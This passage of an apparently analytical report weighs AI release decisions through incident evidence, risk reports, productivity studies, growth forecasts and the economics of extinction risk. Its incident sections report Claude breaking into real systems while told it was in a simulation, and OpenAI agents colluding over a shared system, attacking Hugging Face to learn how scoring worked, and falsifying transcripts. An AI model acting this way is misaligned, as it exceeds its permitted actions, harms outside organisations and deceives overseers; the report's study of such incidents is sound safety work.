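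Believing that a situation is a test might also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude broke into other organisations' systems. The evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the test to the real internet. A model that thinks its target is simulated has little reason to hold back, so these cases may exaggerate how Claude would behave in ordinary use. They also show that telling a model it is in a simulation is a poor substitute for disconnecting it from the internet.

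### What incident records add

Past incidents provide evidence of actual harm, which tests cannot, but the records are incomplete. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the public AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than the year before. The database relies heavily on news reports, so part of the increase may come from journalists paying more attention. To calculate an incident rate, an analyst would also need to know how often people used AI without an incident.

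Cybercrime records have similar gaps. Attackers rarely publicise their failures, and victims often don't report attacks because they want to protect their reputations. If victims reported only half of the 20 successful attacks in the ransomware example, an analyst who relied on the reports would put the baseline at $50 million instead of $100 million, and would also estimate the added harm from AI at half its true value.

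Even a company searching its own records can miss an incident. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three break-ins. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it found a fourth in a set that the search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious. That is fairly reassuring about Anthropic's tests, although the search relied on an AI model to judge the behaviour of similar models.

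The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate what caused the worst ones. METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major companies. Incidents that did no damage are also worth logging, because they show which links in a risk model have already failed.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case is the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating it. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

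OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and the agents given them began looking for ways to cheat. They found traces of other agents in a shared system for installing software and turned the system into a message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there over the following days. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

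Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks. They didn't simply submit them, because they believed the scoring system would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face on 11 July. METR thinks they did so mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Their reasoning showed they knew the attack was outside their task. As METR understands it, the check they feared did not exist, so they could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

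The evidence has limits. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential information from the report, though METR describes the important removals. The investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. Some of the agents that produced the transcripts had also learned to falsify them, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of those it checked. The investigators admit considering whether a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, though they stand by their conclusions.

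The attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, and people have interpreted this in opposite ways. Amodei took the attack as a reason to slow AI development. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, regard the attack mainly as a security failure. They argue that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented it. In their account, the agents were far from able to cause serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done, so the public found out early and reacted strongly. They take the small damage as evidence that dangerous behaviour will usually become visible while it is still fairly harmless, which gives companies time to respond. But they concede that controlling stronger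 agents will take new research, and that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

A risk model makes it easier to see what Amodei disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan about. For agents to cause a catastrophe, they must act against their instructions, get past the company's controls, and be capable of enormous damage. The July attack showed that the first two can happen together, and it involved hundreds of agents, which few analysts would have put in a scenario beforehand. It provided much less evidence about the third. Amodei expects agents to become capable of enormous damage within months, while Kapoor and Narayanan expect that better controls can keep up if companies invest in them. The attack did little damage, which is compatible with both forecasts.

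The attack also has limited bearing on whether to release a model to the public. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes it mainly to an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. If the hypothetical company spent its six months running similar tests without better controls, the tests themselves would carry some of the risk.

### One risk report, two explanations

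Anthropic and METR have both assessed the risk from the same models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. It supports this conclusion with a risk model expressed in words. Anthropic considers it unlikely that its models have strong hidden abilities, and very unlikely that they have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects all their behaviour. If they did, Anthropic thinks its precautions would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

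Readers can interpret those words as very different numbers. Someone who takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely" to mean 70% would put the chance that such misalignment exists and gets past the precautions at 0.3%. Someone who takes them to mean 5% and 55% would put it at 2.25%. The chance of a catastrophe would be lower, because the model would also have to attempt one and succeed. But if the hypothetical company's risk report used the same words, one reader could conclude that further testing would prevent almost no harm, and another that it might well justify the delay.

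In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing.

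The two explanations lead to different expectations about the next model. If good training and safeguards keep the risk low, it can stay low as models improve, as long as the company maintains those protections. But there is less reason for confidence with each more capable model if the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited. A developer that accepted METR's explanation would have to reassess the risk for a new model, even if the previous one had caused no harm.

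METR reached a similarly qualified conclusion about AI that automates AI research. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on this subject. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have resolved the question.

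## Estimating the benefits

The hypothetical model's benefit of $20 billion a year is as uncertain as the chance that it causes a catastrophe. There is more evidence on benefits, because many people already use AI at work, but most experiments measure only how quickly people finish a task. To turn those measurements into a yearly figure, the company would have to estimate how much a firm gains from finishing tasks faster, how many firms will use the model, and how much better off people will be as a result.

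### Time saved on tasks

A productivity trial is designed like an uplift study, except that the task is useful. In 2023 Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang asked 453 professionals to write documents such as press releases and short reports, and gave half of them ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time on average, and graders scored their work 18% higher. The same year, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 758 management consultants. On tasks that suited the model, consultants who used it worked about 25% faster than those who didn't. On a task designed so that the model would get it wrong, they were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer. Researchers can get very different results depending on which tasks they choose.

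In early 2025, METR instead let sixteen experienced software developers choose the tasks. They listed 246 on projects they knew well, and METR decided at random which ones they could do with AI. The tasks where AI was allowed took 19% longer (uncertainty range 2% to 39%). The developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, as the blogger Dubach (2026) points out, so a company can't safely rely on what its customers say about the time they save.

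That result soon went out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the returning developers' time by 18% and the newcomers' by 4%, although the range of uncertainty around each estimate included a slowdown of up to 9%. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did held back certain tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people.

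Trials like this become harder to run as AI becomes more useful, because the people who gain most from it are the least willing to work without it. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once while working on something else, so they couldn't easily tell how long each task had taken.

### From a faster task to a more productive firm

A large time saving on one task can be a much smaller saving for a firm. Dubach estimates that writing code is only 25–35% of the work of producing software. Suppose a project takes 100 days, including 30 days of coding. If AI halves the coding time, the project takes 85 days, so a 50% saving on coding shortens the project by only 15%. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, the other 70 days of planning, reviewing and testing would remain.

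The firm would save more if AI also sped up those other stages, and less if reviewers needed longer to check the AI's code. It could also benefit without saving any time. Some of METR's developers took on different kinds of tasks when they had AI, or wrote more tests and documentation, and timing their tasks doesn't capture the value of those changes.

Firms also have to use the model. The Anthropic economist Anton Korinek says in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) that AI will have no economic impact "if the AI can do amazing things but nobody uses it". US Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all.

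Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't can exaggerate AI's effect on productivity. Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business news site, describes an OECD study of firms in 15 countries in which those using AI were often more productive. Part of the gap came from the skilled staff and technology these firms already had. The hypothetical company would overestimate the model's benefits if it included that part of the gap.

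### Jobs and wages

If AI lets firms produce more with fewer people, the effect should eventually appear in employment figures. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that output in the main white-collar sectors, which account for more than 40% of US GDP, kept growing while their employment fell 1.9% from its November 2022 peak. Gad Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, argues that these sectors have driven a surge in American productivity. Carollo and colleagues agree that productivity growth has risen, but think most of the rise predates generative AI and that AI has added little so far.

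In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, which estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had followed its 2005–2019 path. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Firms are mostly hiring fewer people rather than dismissing them.

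The size of the gap depends on the starting point. Earlier in 2026, Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs* instead extended the trend from the years 2015 to 2019, when white-collar employment grew 1.9% a year, and found a gap twice as large. The cause is also uncertain, and the November report cautions that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain some of the gap. If AI is the main cause, firms are getting the same work done with fewer people, which is a benefit to set against the harm to those they didn't hire. If interest rates are the main cause, the gap shouldn't count as either a benefit or a harm of AI.

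Payroll records provide better evidence that AI is part of the cause. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 16% relative to less exposed ones, while it stayed stable for experienced workers. The estimate accounts for firm-wide events, so a general hiring freeze cannot easily explain it. The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI replaces work instead of assisting with it. But graduates were already entering exposed jobs at lower rates before ChatGPT was released in late 2022, so AI is unlikely to explain all of their difficulties.

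Studies also disagree about whether AI has mainly affected employment or wages. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms adjusted mainly through employment, not pay. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026), who work for the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations using records of how people use Claude. They found that after 2023, real wage growth fell by 6.7% in highly exposed occupations, with no detectable effect on employment. The two results are hard to reconcile because hiring fewer low-paid beginners would normally raise an occupation's average wage.

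### Adding up the gains across the economy

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu proposed a simple way to estimate AI's effect on a whole economy. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out his calculation, which multiplies four numbers: the share of the economy's work that AI could affect (20%), the share of that work that would be profitable to automate (23%), the average saving in labour costs (27%), and labour's share of the value produced (53.5%). He got the 27% by averaging the results of two experiments, one of which was Noy and Zhang's.

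0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66%.

AI would therefore raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and equipment, by 0.66% over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put their own estimates into the same formula and got 6.8%. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar approach for three scenarios up to 2030.

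| | Work AI could affect | Share of it automated | Cost saving | Labour's share | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% in ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% in ten years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 26% | 60% | 0.7% in six years |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 36% | 60% | 3.1% in six years |
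| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 55% | 60% | 13.4% in six years |

Korinek and colleagues measure the saving on a different scale, converted here to a percentage, so their rows don't multiply out exactly. Each of Aghion and Bunel's estimates is at most three times Acemoglu's, but their result is ten times as large because the differences multiply, a weakness that risk models share.

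These productivity gains exclude the output from additional machines and data centres, which GDP includes. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports three scenarios from the Anthropic Institute. By 2030, US GDP would be 1.6% larger than without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3% larger in the substantial one and 32% larger in the extreme one. The Institute did not say how likely each scenario is.

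### Why some models predict explosive growth

Acemoglu's formula can't produce explosive growth, because it counts a single saving on a fixed set of tasks. In other models, the gains compound. Each additional machine normally adds less output than the last, because a factory eventually runs out of people to operate the machines. If AI can also do those people's work, its owners can keep increasing output by spending the proceeds on more AI. Suppose $100 of chips and machines produce $40 of output a year after their owners replace what wears out, and the owners reinvest half. They will have $120 of equipment after one year and $144 after two, so output grows 20% a year as long as nothing else runs short.

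Epoch AI's GATE model includes this kind of feedback. Under its standard settings, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of economically useful tasks. Growth above 30% requires AI to automate about 50–70% of them. Amodei expects AI to raise growth to something like 10–15% a year.

The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that such growth is possible in theory, but they argue that it depends on five assumptions:

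- AI automates work quickly throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI produces, instead of turning to things it can't supply, such as land or the company of a person.
- Firms keep investing, and somebody can afford to buy the output.
- Cyberattacks that use AI don't destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research and so makes technology improve explosively.

Moll and Imas doubt that all five will hold within 10–15 years. The first looks especially doubtful because most firms barely use AI, and the software project in which coding became instant but 70 days of other work remained illustrates the problem with the second. They consider annual growth above 10% extremely unlikely in that period and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. Even that would be remarkable, since an economy growing at 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years.

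They believe AI's abilities are already growing explosively. Their dispute with Amodei is about how an economy responds, so more progress in AI would not settle it quickly.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth have varied widely for years. Cunningham (2025) lists several from spring 2023. The consultancy McKinsey expected generative AI to add 0.1–0.6 percentage points to annual growth, while a group of economists expected it to add 2.8 points.

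The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median economist expected the US economy to grow 2.5% a year, slightly faster than most official forecasts. On average, the economists gave a 14% chance that by 2030 AI would outperform people at many tasks and run businesses as well as a competent chief executive. Even in that case, their median forecast was growth of 3.5% a year, with a typical 80% range for 2050 of 1% to 7%. They pointed out that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, and that power plants and data centres take years to build.

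A later version of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, puts the experts' forecast for rapid progress at about 4%. It also finds that the experts disagree mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive.

The latest surveys are fairly optimistic. In an October 2026 *Financial Times* survey of 94 economists, reported by Huxiu, 54% expected many or nearly all G20 economies to gain significantly from AI over the next decade. Macroeconomists in a survey published in December, described in Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026), expected growth to continue and thought the next recession would most likely begin in 2029 or later. They thought its most likely cause would be a collapse in AI spending. Some of AI's current contribution to growth comes from building data centres,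 and this could reverse if investors lose confidence.

GDP is also an imperfect measure of benefit. If a free chatbot helps somebody understand a diagnosis, that person is better off, but GDP hardly changes. Moll and Imas acknowledge that GDP may miss some of AI's gains for this reason. GDP can also hide costs. Carollo and colleagues find that demand from data centres has raised the prices of memory chips and other goods enough to increase US inflation, so people who never use AI also pay higher prices.

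### From a discovery to a life saved

AI has already shown scientific ability. In 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids move. In November, OpenAI's paper *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* showed that its general-purpose models could design new proteins with some help from specialised biology models. UA.News reported that about 11% of the designs attached to their targets in laboratory tests.

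A mathematical proof is finished once somebody has checked it, but finding a protein that attaches to its target is only the first step in developing a medicine. Researchers have to find out whether it affects the disease, whether it harms animals, and what dose people can tolerate. They must then test it on larger and larger groups of patients, and roughly nine in ten candidates that enter human trials are never approved. If a drug is approved, a company still has to manufacture it, doctors have to prescribe it, and somebody has to pay for it.

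Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. He expects AI to produce far more candidates and warns that they could overwhelm regulators. He would let companies replace some tests, such as those for toxicity and dosage, with AI simulations once the simulations work. More effective drugs would also need smaller trials. But nobody can simulate a side effect that science doesn't yet understand, and some effects take years to appear in a patient.

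The hypothetical company could estimate its model's medical benefits in the same way as a risk. Suppose that in each year of use, the model helps researchers find 20 drug candidates that nobody would otherwise have found. If one in ten is approved and each approved drug saves 1,000 lives, the model saves 2,000 lives. At the $10 million per life assumed for the catastrophe, those lives are worth $20 billion, which equals the model's entire assumed benefit. If only one in 20 is approved and half of the patients it saves would have survived with another treatment, the benefit falls to $5 billion. On Amodei's timetable, hardly any of these patients would benefit before about 2034.

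### The cost of a six-month delay

The company can also check its $20 billion figure against estimates for the whole economy. Acemoglu's 0.66% gain, once fully realized, would be worth about $200 billion a year to a US economy of roughly $30 trillion. If the model accounted for a tenth of that gain, it would be worth $20 billion a year. A tenth of the gain Aghion and Bunel estimate would be worth about $200 billion a year. If customers could do most of the same work with existing models, the new one might account for only a hundredth of Acemoglu's gain, or $2 billion a year.

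| Benefit a year | Benefit given up in six months | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $1 billion | 0.1% |
| $20 billion | $10 billion | 1% |
| $200 billion | $100 billion | 10% |

If testing would lower the chance of catastrophe from 3% to 2.5%, waiting would be worthwhile only at the lowest estimate of the benefits. If testing would halve the risk, waiting would be worthwhile at the two lowest estimates. At the highest estimate, the company should release now even if testing would remove the whole 3% risk, because waiting would prevent $30 billion of expected harm but cost $100 billion. People who agree about the risk can therefore reach opposite decisions because they disagree about the benefits.

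A delay only postpones some benefits, although the table counts them all as lost. A firm can replace its old accounting software in July instead of January, for example. Suppose customers would still receive $6 billion of the $10 billion in benefits, but six months late, which would make those benefits worth 1.5% less. They would lose about $0.1 billion on that part and the other $4 billion entirely. The delay would then cost $4.1 billion, and the break-even probability would fall from 1% to 0.41%.

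Later progress cannot help people who die during the delay. If a drug would save 1,000 lives a year and reaches patients six months late, 500 people die who might have lived. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, but he still wants AI to advance more slowly.

But a six-month delay to a model might not delay a drug by six months. If hospitals and regulators already have more drug candidates than they can test, a new one would wait for much of that time anyway. Benefits that come directly from using the model, such as catching a doctor's mistake, would arrive the full six months late. The loss could also be larger than the table shows if the company needs this model to develop its next one, because the next model's benefits would be delayed too.

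### Who receives the benefits

A total of $20 billion a year can also hide large losses. The model might bring its owners and customers $30 billion while costing other people $10 billion in wages. Edlich and Slok estimate that AI already costs 5.8 million American workers $28 billion a year in lost income, and they think employers are keeping this money as profit. If so, society as a whole is no poorer, and the workers' loss would not appear in a calculation of total benefits. But low earners lost the most, with no significant effect on the highest earners.

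Larger gains could be divided more unequally. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the economy is 32% larger by 2030 but unemployment is nearly 12%. The economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected that, if AI progress was rapid, the richest tenth of Americans would own 75% of the country's wealth by 2030 and 80% by 2050.

Governments could use some of the gains to compensate people who lose out. Amodei argues that rapid growth would make this affordable, and he suggests wage insurance, training grants and, if the demand for labour fell permanently, a basic income. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, would rather use the money to create jobs in care, education and public services. About 72% of the surveyed economists supported retraining for workers whose jobs AI threatens, but on average they gave it only a 10%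 chance of becoming policy. So the hypothetical company should be wary of assuming that the people who lose their jobs will share in the $20 billion.

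## Putting lives, money and future generations on one scale

In the hypothetical case, each death is valued at $10 million, a typical value of a statistical life. Regulators infer this figure from what people pay to reduce small risks, and it can mislead when the risk is that everyone dies.

### What the price of a life measures

The US Environmental Protection Agency's guide *Mortality Risk Valuation* explains the idea with an example. Suppose 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to lower their own chance of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die that year. The $10 million does not measure what they would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

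Economists get such figures by asking people, or by observing what they pay for smoke alarms and the extra pay employers offer for dangerous work. US agencies rely mainly on wages. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) put the value at $9.1 million for 2012, and adjustments for prices and incomes have raised it to $14.2 million for 2025. At that value, the hypothetical catastrophe would cost $1.42 trillion, and the break-even probability would fall from 1% to 0.7%.

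The wage evidence is disputed. The statistics blog post *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (January 2026) challenges the claim that dangerous jobs pay more because of the danger. If workers don't know the risks or can't find safer jobs, their wages reveal little about how they value their lives. The EPA (2024) also says that the figure would ideally be specific to the people a policy affects and the kind of death it prevents, but that analysts usually have to borrow one from existing studies. The kind of death matters if, for instance, people dread an engineered disease more than a fall from a roof.

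These disputes have a limited effect on the hypothetical case. The Department of Transportation's 2021 range of about $7 million to $16.5 million per life would put the break-even between 1.4% and 0.6%. The method also suits the case fairly well. If all the potential victims were Americans and testing halved the 3% risk, each American's chance of dying would fall by about 1 in 220,000. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $45 to each American, and the delay would cost each about $30.

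### If everyone might die

Suppose the company fears human extinction instead. Eight billion lives valued at $10 million each come to $80 quadrillion, roughly 700 times the world's annual economic output. The break-even probability is now $10 billion divided by $80 quadrillion, or one in eight million.

The value of a statistical life seems a poor guide to a loss this large. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck warn in *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* that it applies only to small changes in risk, and that people would pay much more to avoid certain or highly probable death. Someone who pays $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of death may not accept certain death for any sum.

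But nobody has to put a price on certain death to calculate the break-even. Lowering each person's risk of death by one in eight million is worth $1.25 to each of them, and eight billion people paying $1.25 would cover the $10 billion cost of the delay. The method breaks down for larger reductions. Lowering the risk by 1.5 percentage points would be worth $150,000 a person, which is more than most people own. But a reduction that large would so clearly justify the delay that the company hardly needs the exact figure.

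A more serious objection is that most of the world is poorer than the United States and would pay less. If the worldwide average were $1 million, the break-even would be one in 800,000. But the studies measure what people pay to protect themselves while everyone else survives, so they leave out the loss of everyone's children and of all that humanity might still do. Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that many people think extinction would be terrible for reasons beyond the deaths of billions.

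Replacing 100,000 deaths with eight billion changes the break-even by a factor of 80,000, while the whole range of benefit estimates, from $2 billion to $200 billion a year, changes it by a factor of 100. Even a remote chance of extinction can therefore add more expected harm than the original case. Suppose one in 10,000 catastrophes of the kind the company fears would spread and kill everybody. Halving the 3% risk would then prevent $15 billion of expected harm from ordinary catastrophes and $120 billion from extinction.

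The same arithmetic can support releasing the model. A one-in-a-million chance that the delay led to extinction, perhaps by letting a reckless rival take the lead, would add $80 billion to the cost of waiting. Once extinction is in the calculation, the $10 billion of lost benefit hardly matters, and the decision depends on whether waiting makes extinction more or less likely. People have very little evidence about probabilities that small.

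### Future people and the discount rate

Extinction would also prevent future people from existing. How much this adds to the estimated harm depends largely on the discount rate, the percentage by which an analyst reduces the value of a benefit or harm for each year until it happens. Preventing a $1 trillion harm ten years from now is worth $744 billion today at a rate of 3% a year, but $508 billion at 7%.

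Economists discount money because people can invest it, and because people in the future will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less to them. Some also include pure time preference, which gives later wellbeing less weight simply because it comes later. Pure time preference is harder to defend for lives, because people who die later will not suffer any less. At 3% a year, one death today counts as much as 19 deaths a century from now.

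A more widely accepted reason to discount future benefits is that humanity might not survive to enjoy them. *Extinction risk and longtermism* describes this as the usual approach in economics. The 2006 Stern Review of climate change took this approach and assumed a 0.1% annual chance of extinction. But the company's decision might change that chance, so the company can't treat the discount rate as fixed.

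Suppose 100 million people would be born every year for as long as humanity survived. Discounted at 3% a year, all future people together would count as much as 3.3 billion people alive now, while at 0.1% they would count as much as 100 billion.

| What the calculation counts | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 1% |
| Eight billion deaths | 1 in 8 million |
| Eight billion deaths and future people, discounted at 3% | 1 in 11 million |
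| Eight billion deaths and future people, discounted at 0.1% | 1 in 108 million |

Someone who gives future people great weight could justify almost any sacrifice today. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider this a reason for governments not to rely on this reasoning. A government that took it seriously could have to impose heavy taxes, cut medical care and build underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation, which most voters would reject.

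Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending far more to prevent catastrophes. Their example is a $400 billion programme that would lower the chance of a nuclear war, pandemic or AI disaster killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points over a decade. That would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. Even with each life valued at $7 million and a 7% discount rate, the benefits would be worth $646 billion, about 80% of which would go to Americans alive today. The argument's weak point is the 0.1-point reduction, which rests on Shulman and Thornley's own judgment. If the reduction were 0.05 points, the benefits would be less than the cost under the same conservative assumptions.

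### Jones's model of growth and extinction

So far the benefits have been small compared with human survival. The economist Charles Jones asks what risk people should accept if AI could make everyone enormously richer. In the simpler of the two models that Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, presents, each year of using AI raises consumption per person by *g*, and carries a probability *δ* of killing everyone. A person who consumes *c* gets wellbeing, or utility, of

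*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*¹⁻ᵞ / (1 − *γ*), or *ū* + log *c* if *γ* = 1.

Death has a utility of zero, and the constant *ū* makes life better than death. The number *γ* describes how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Jones then calculates *v*(*c*), the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. In the United States it is about 6, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year. People should keep using AI as long as

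*δ* × *v*(*c*) ≤ *g*.

The left side is the expected loss of life and the right side is the gain in consumption. Jones supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year, a deliberately generous rate. If the annual risk is 1%, the loss is initially 6% and the gain is 10%, so people should start using AI. As they get richer, their lives become more valuable relative to further consumption, and they should stop when *v*(*c*) reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on *γ*.

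| | Years of use | Consumption multiplied by | Extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *γ* = 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| *γ* = 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| *γ* = 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

The difference is large because *γ* determines how much utility extra consumption adds. Suppose today's consumption is 1 and today's utility is 6. When *γ* is 1, consuming 55 times as much raises utility to 10, and further growth can raise it without limit. When *γ* is 2, the same increase raises utility only to 6.98, and even infinite wealth would raise it only to 7. Somebody with the second set of preferences would gain little from great wealth but would lose all their utility in extinction. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the initial loss is 12%, and nobody should start, whichever of these values *γ* has.

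Jones's second model replaces the annual risk with a single gamble. If humanity survives, it gets faster growth and perhaps longer lives. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting. Without AI, growth is 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

| | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *γ* = 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| *γ* = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
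| *γ* = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer lives matter much more than greater wealth when *γ* is 2 or 3. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and an extra year of life doesn't lose value the way an extra dollar does. Caring more about the future can therefore raise or lower the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI extends lives. With a much lower discount rate and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk rises above 90% if AI also halves the death rate, but falls to 3.1% or less if it does not.

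The reliability of these numbers depends on how well *γ* describes attitudes to extinction. Economists usually apply it to choices such as how much to save. Growiec and Prettner object in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) that people's wish to spread consumption over time may have little to do with how much existential risk humanity should accept. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though he notes that many people would disagree.

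He also compares using AI with not using it and acknowledges that a delay might lower the risk. Houlden's Effective Altruism Forum post, *The AI Dilemma*, adds pauses and growth without AI. In a corrected version of the code, pausing is sometimes the best choice. Including pauses brings the comparison closer to the hypothetical company's decision, because a pause postpones the wealth instead of giving it up.

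### How much to spend on reducing the risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), a later paper, addresses a question that avoids the choice between building AI and abandoning it. It begins with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Jones doesn't claim that this was the right amount. But if a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than the country's annual GDP per person.

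His main example assumes a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade and that spending could remove at most half of it. It also assumes that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. For the United States, that would be about $4.7 trillion a year. Giving weight to one future generation as large as the present one raises the best level of spending to 29.5% of GDP.

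Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones also ran ten million simulations with different values. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was low or spending hardly reduced it. In the main example, the best amount would fall to zero if spending were one-fifth as effective.

Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, give a similarly large estimate for pandemics: avoiding major ones would be worth 10% or more of annual consumption. Public health officials know that vaccines and ventilation work, but nobody has comparable evidence of what another trillion dollars would do for AI safety. Jones's results therefore make a better case for testing which safety measures work than for immediately spending 15.8% of GDP on them.

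### Bostrom's case for people now alive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom also gives longer lives a central role, but he counts only people who already exist. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares AI development to risky surgery for a fatal disease, because everyone alive will otherwise die anyway. People now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it at once, instead of never, would therefore raise life expectancy as long as

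(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

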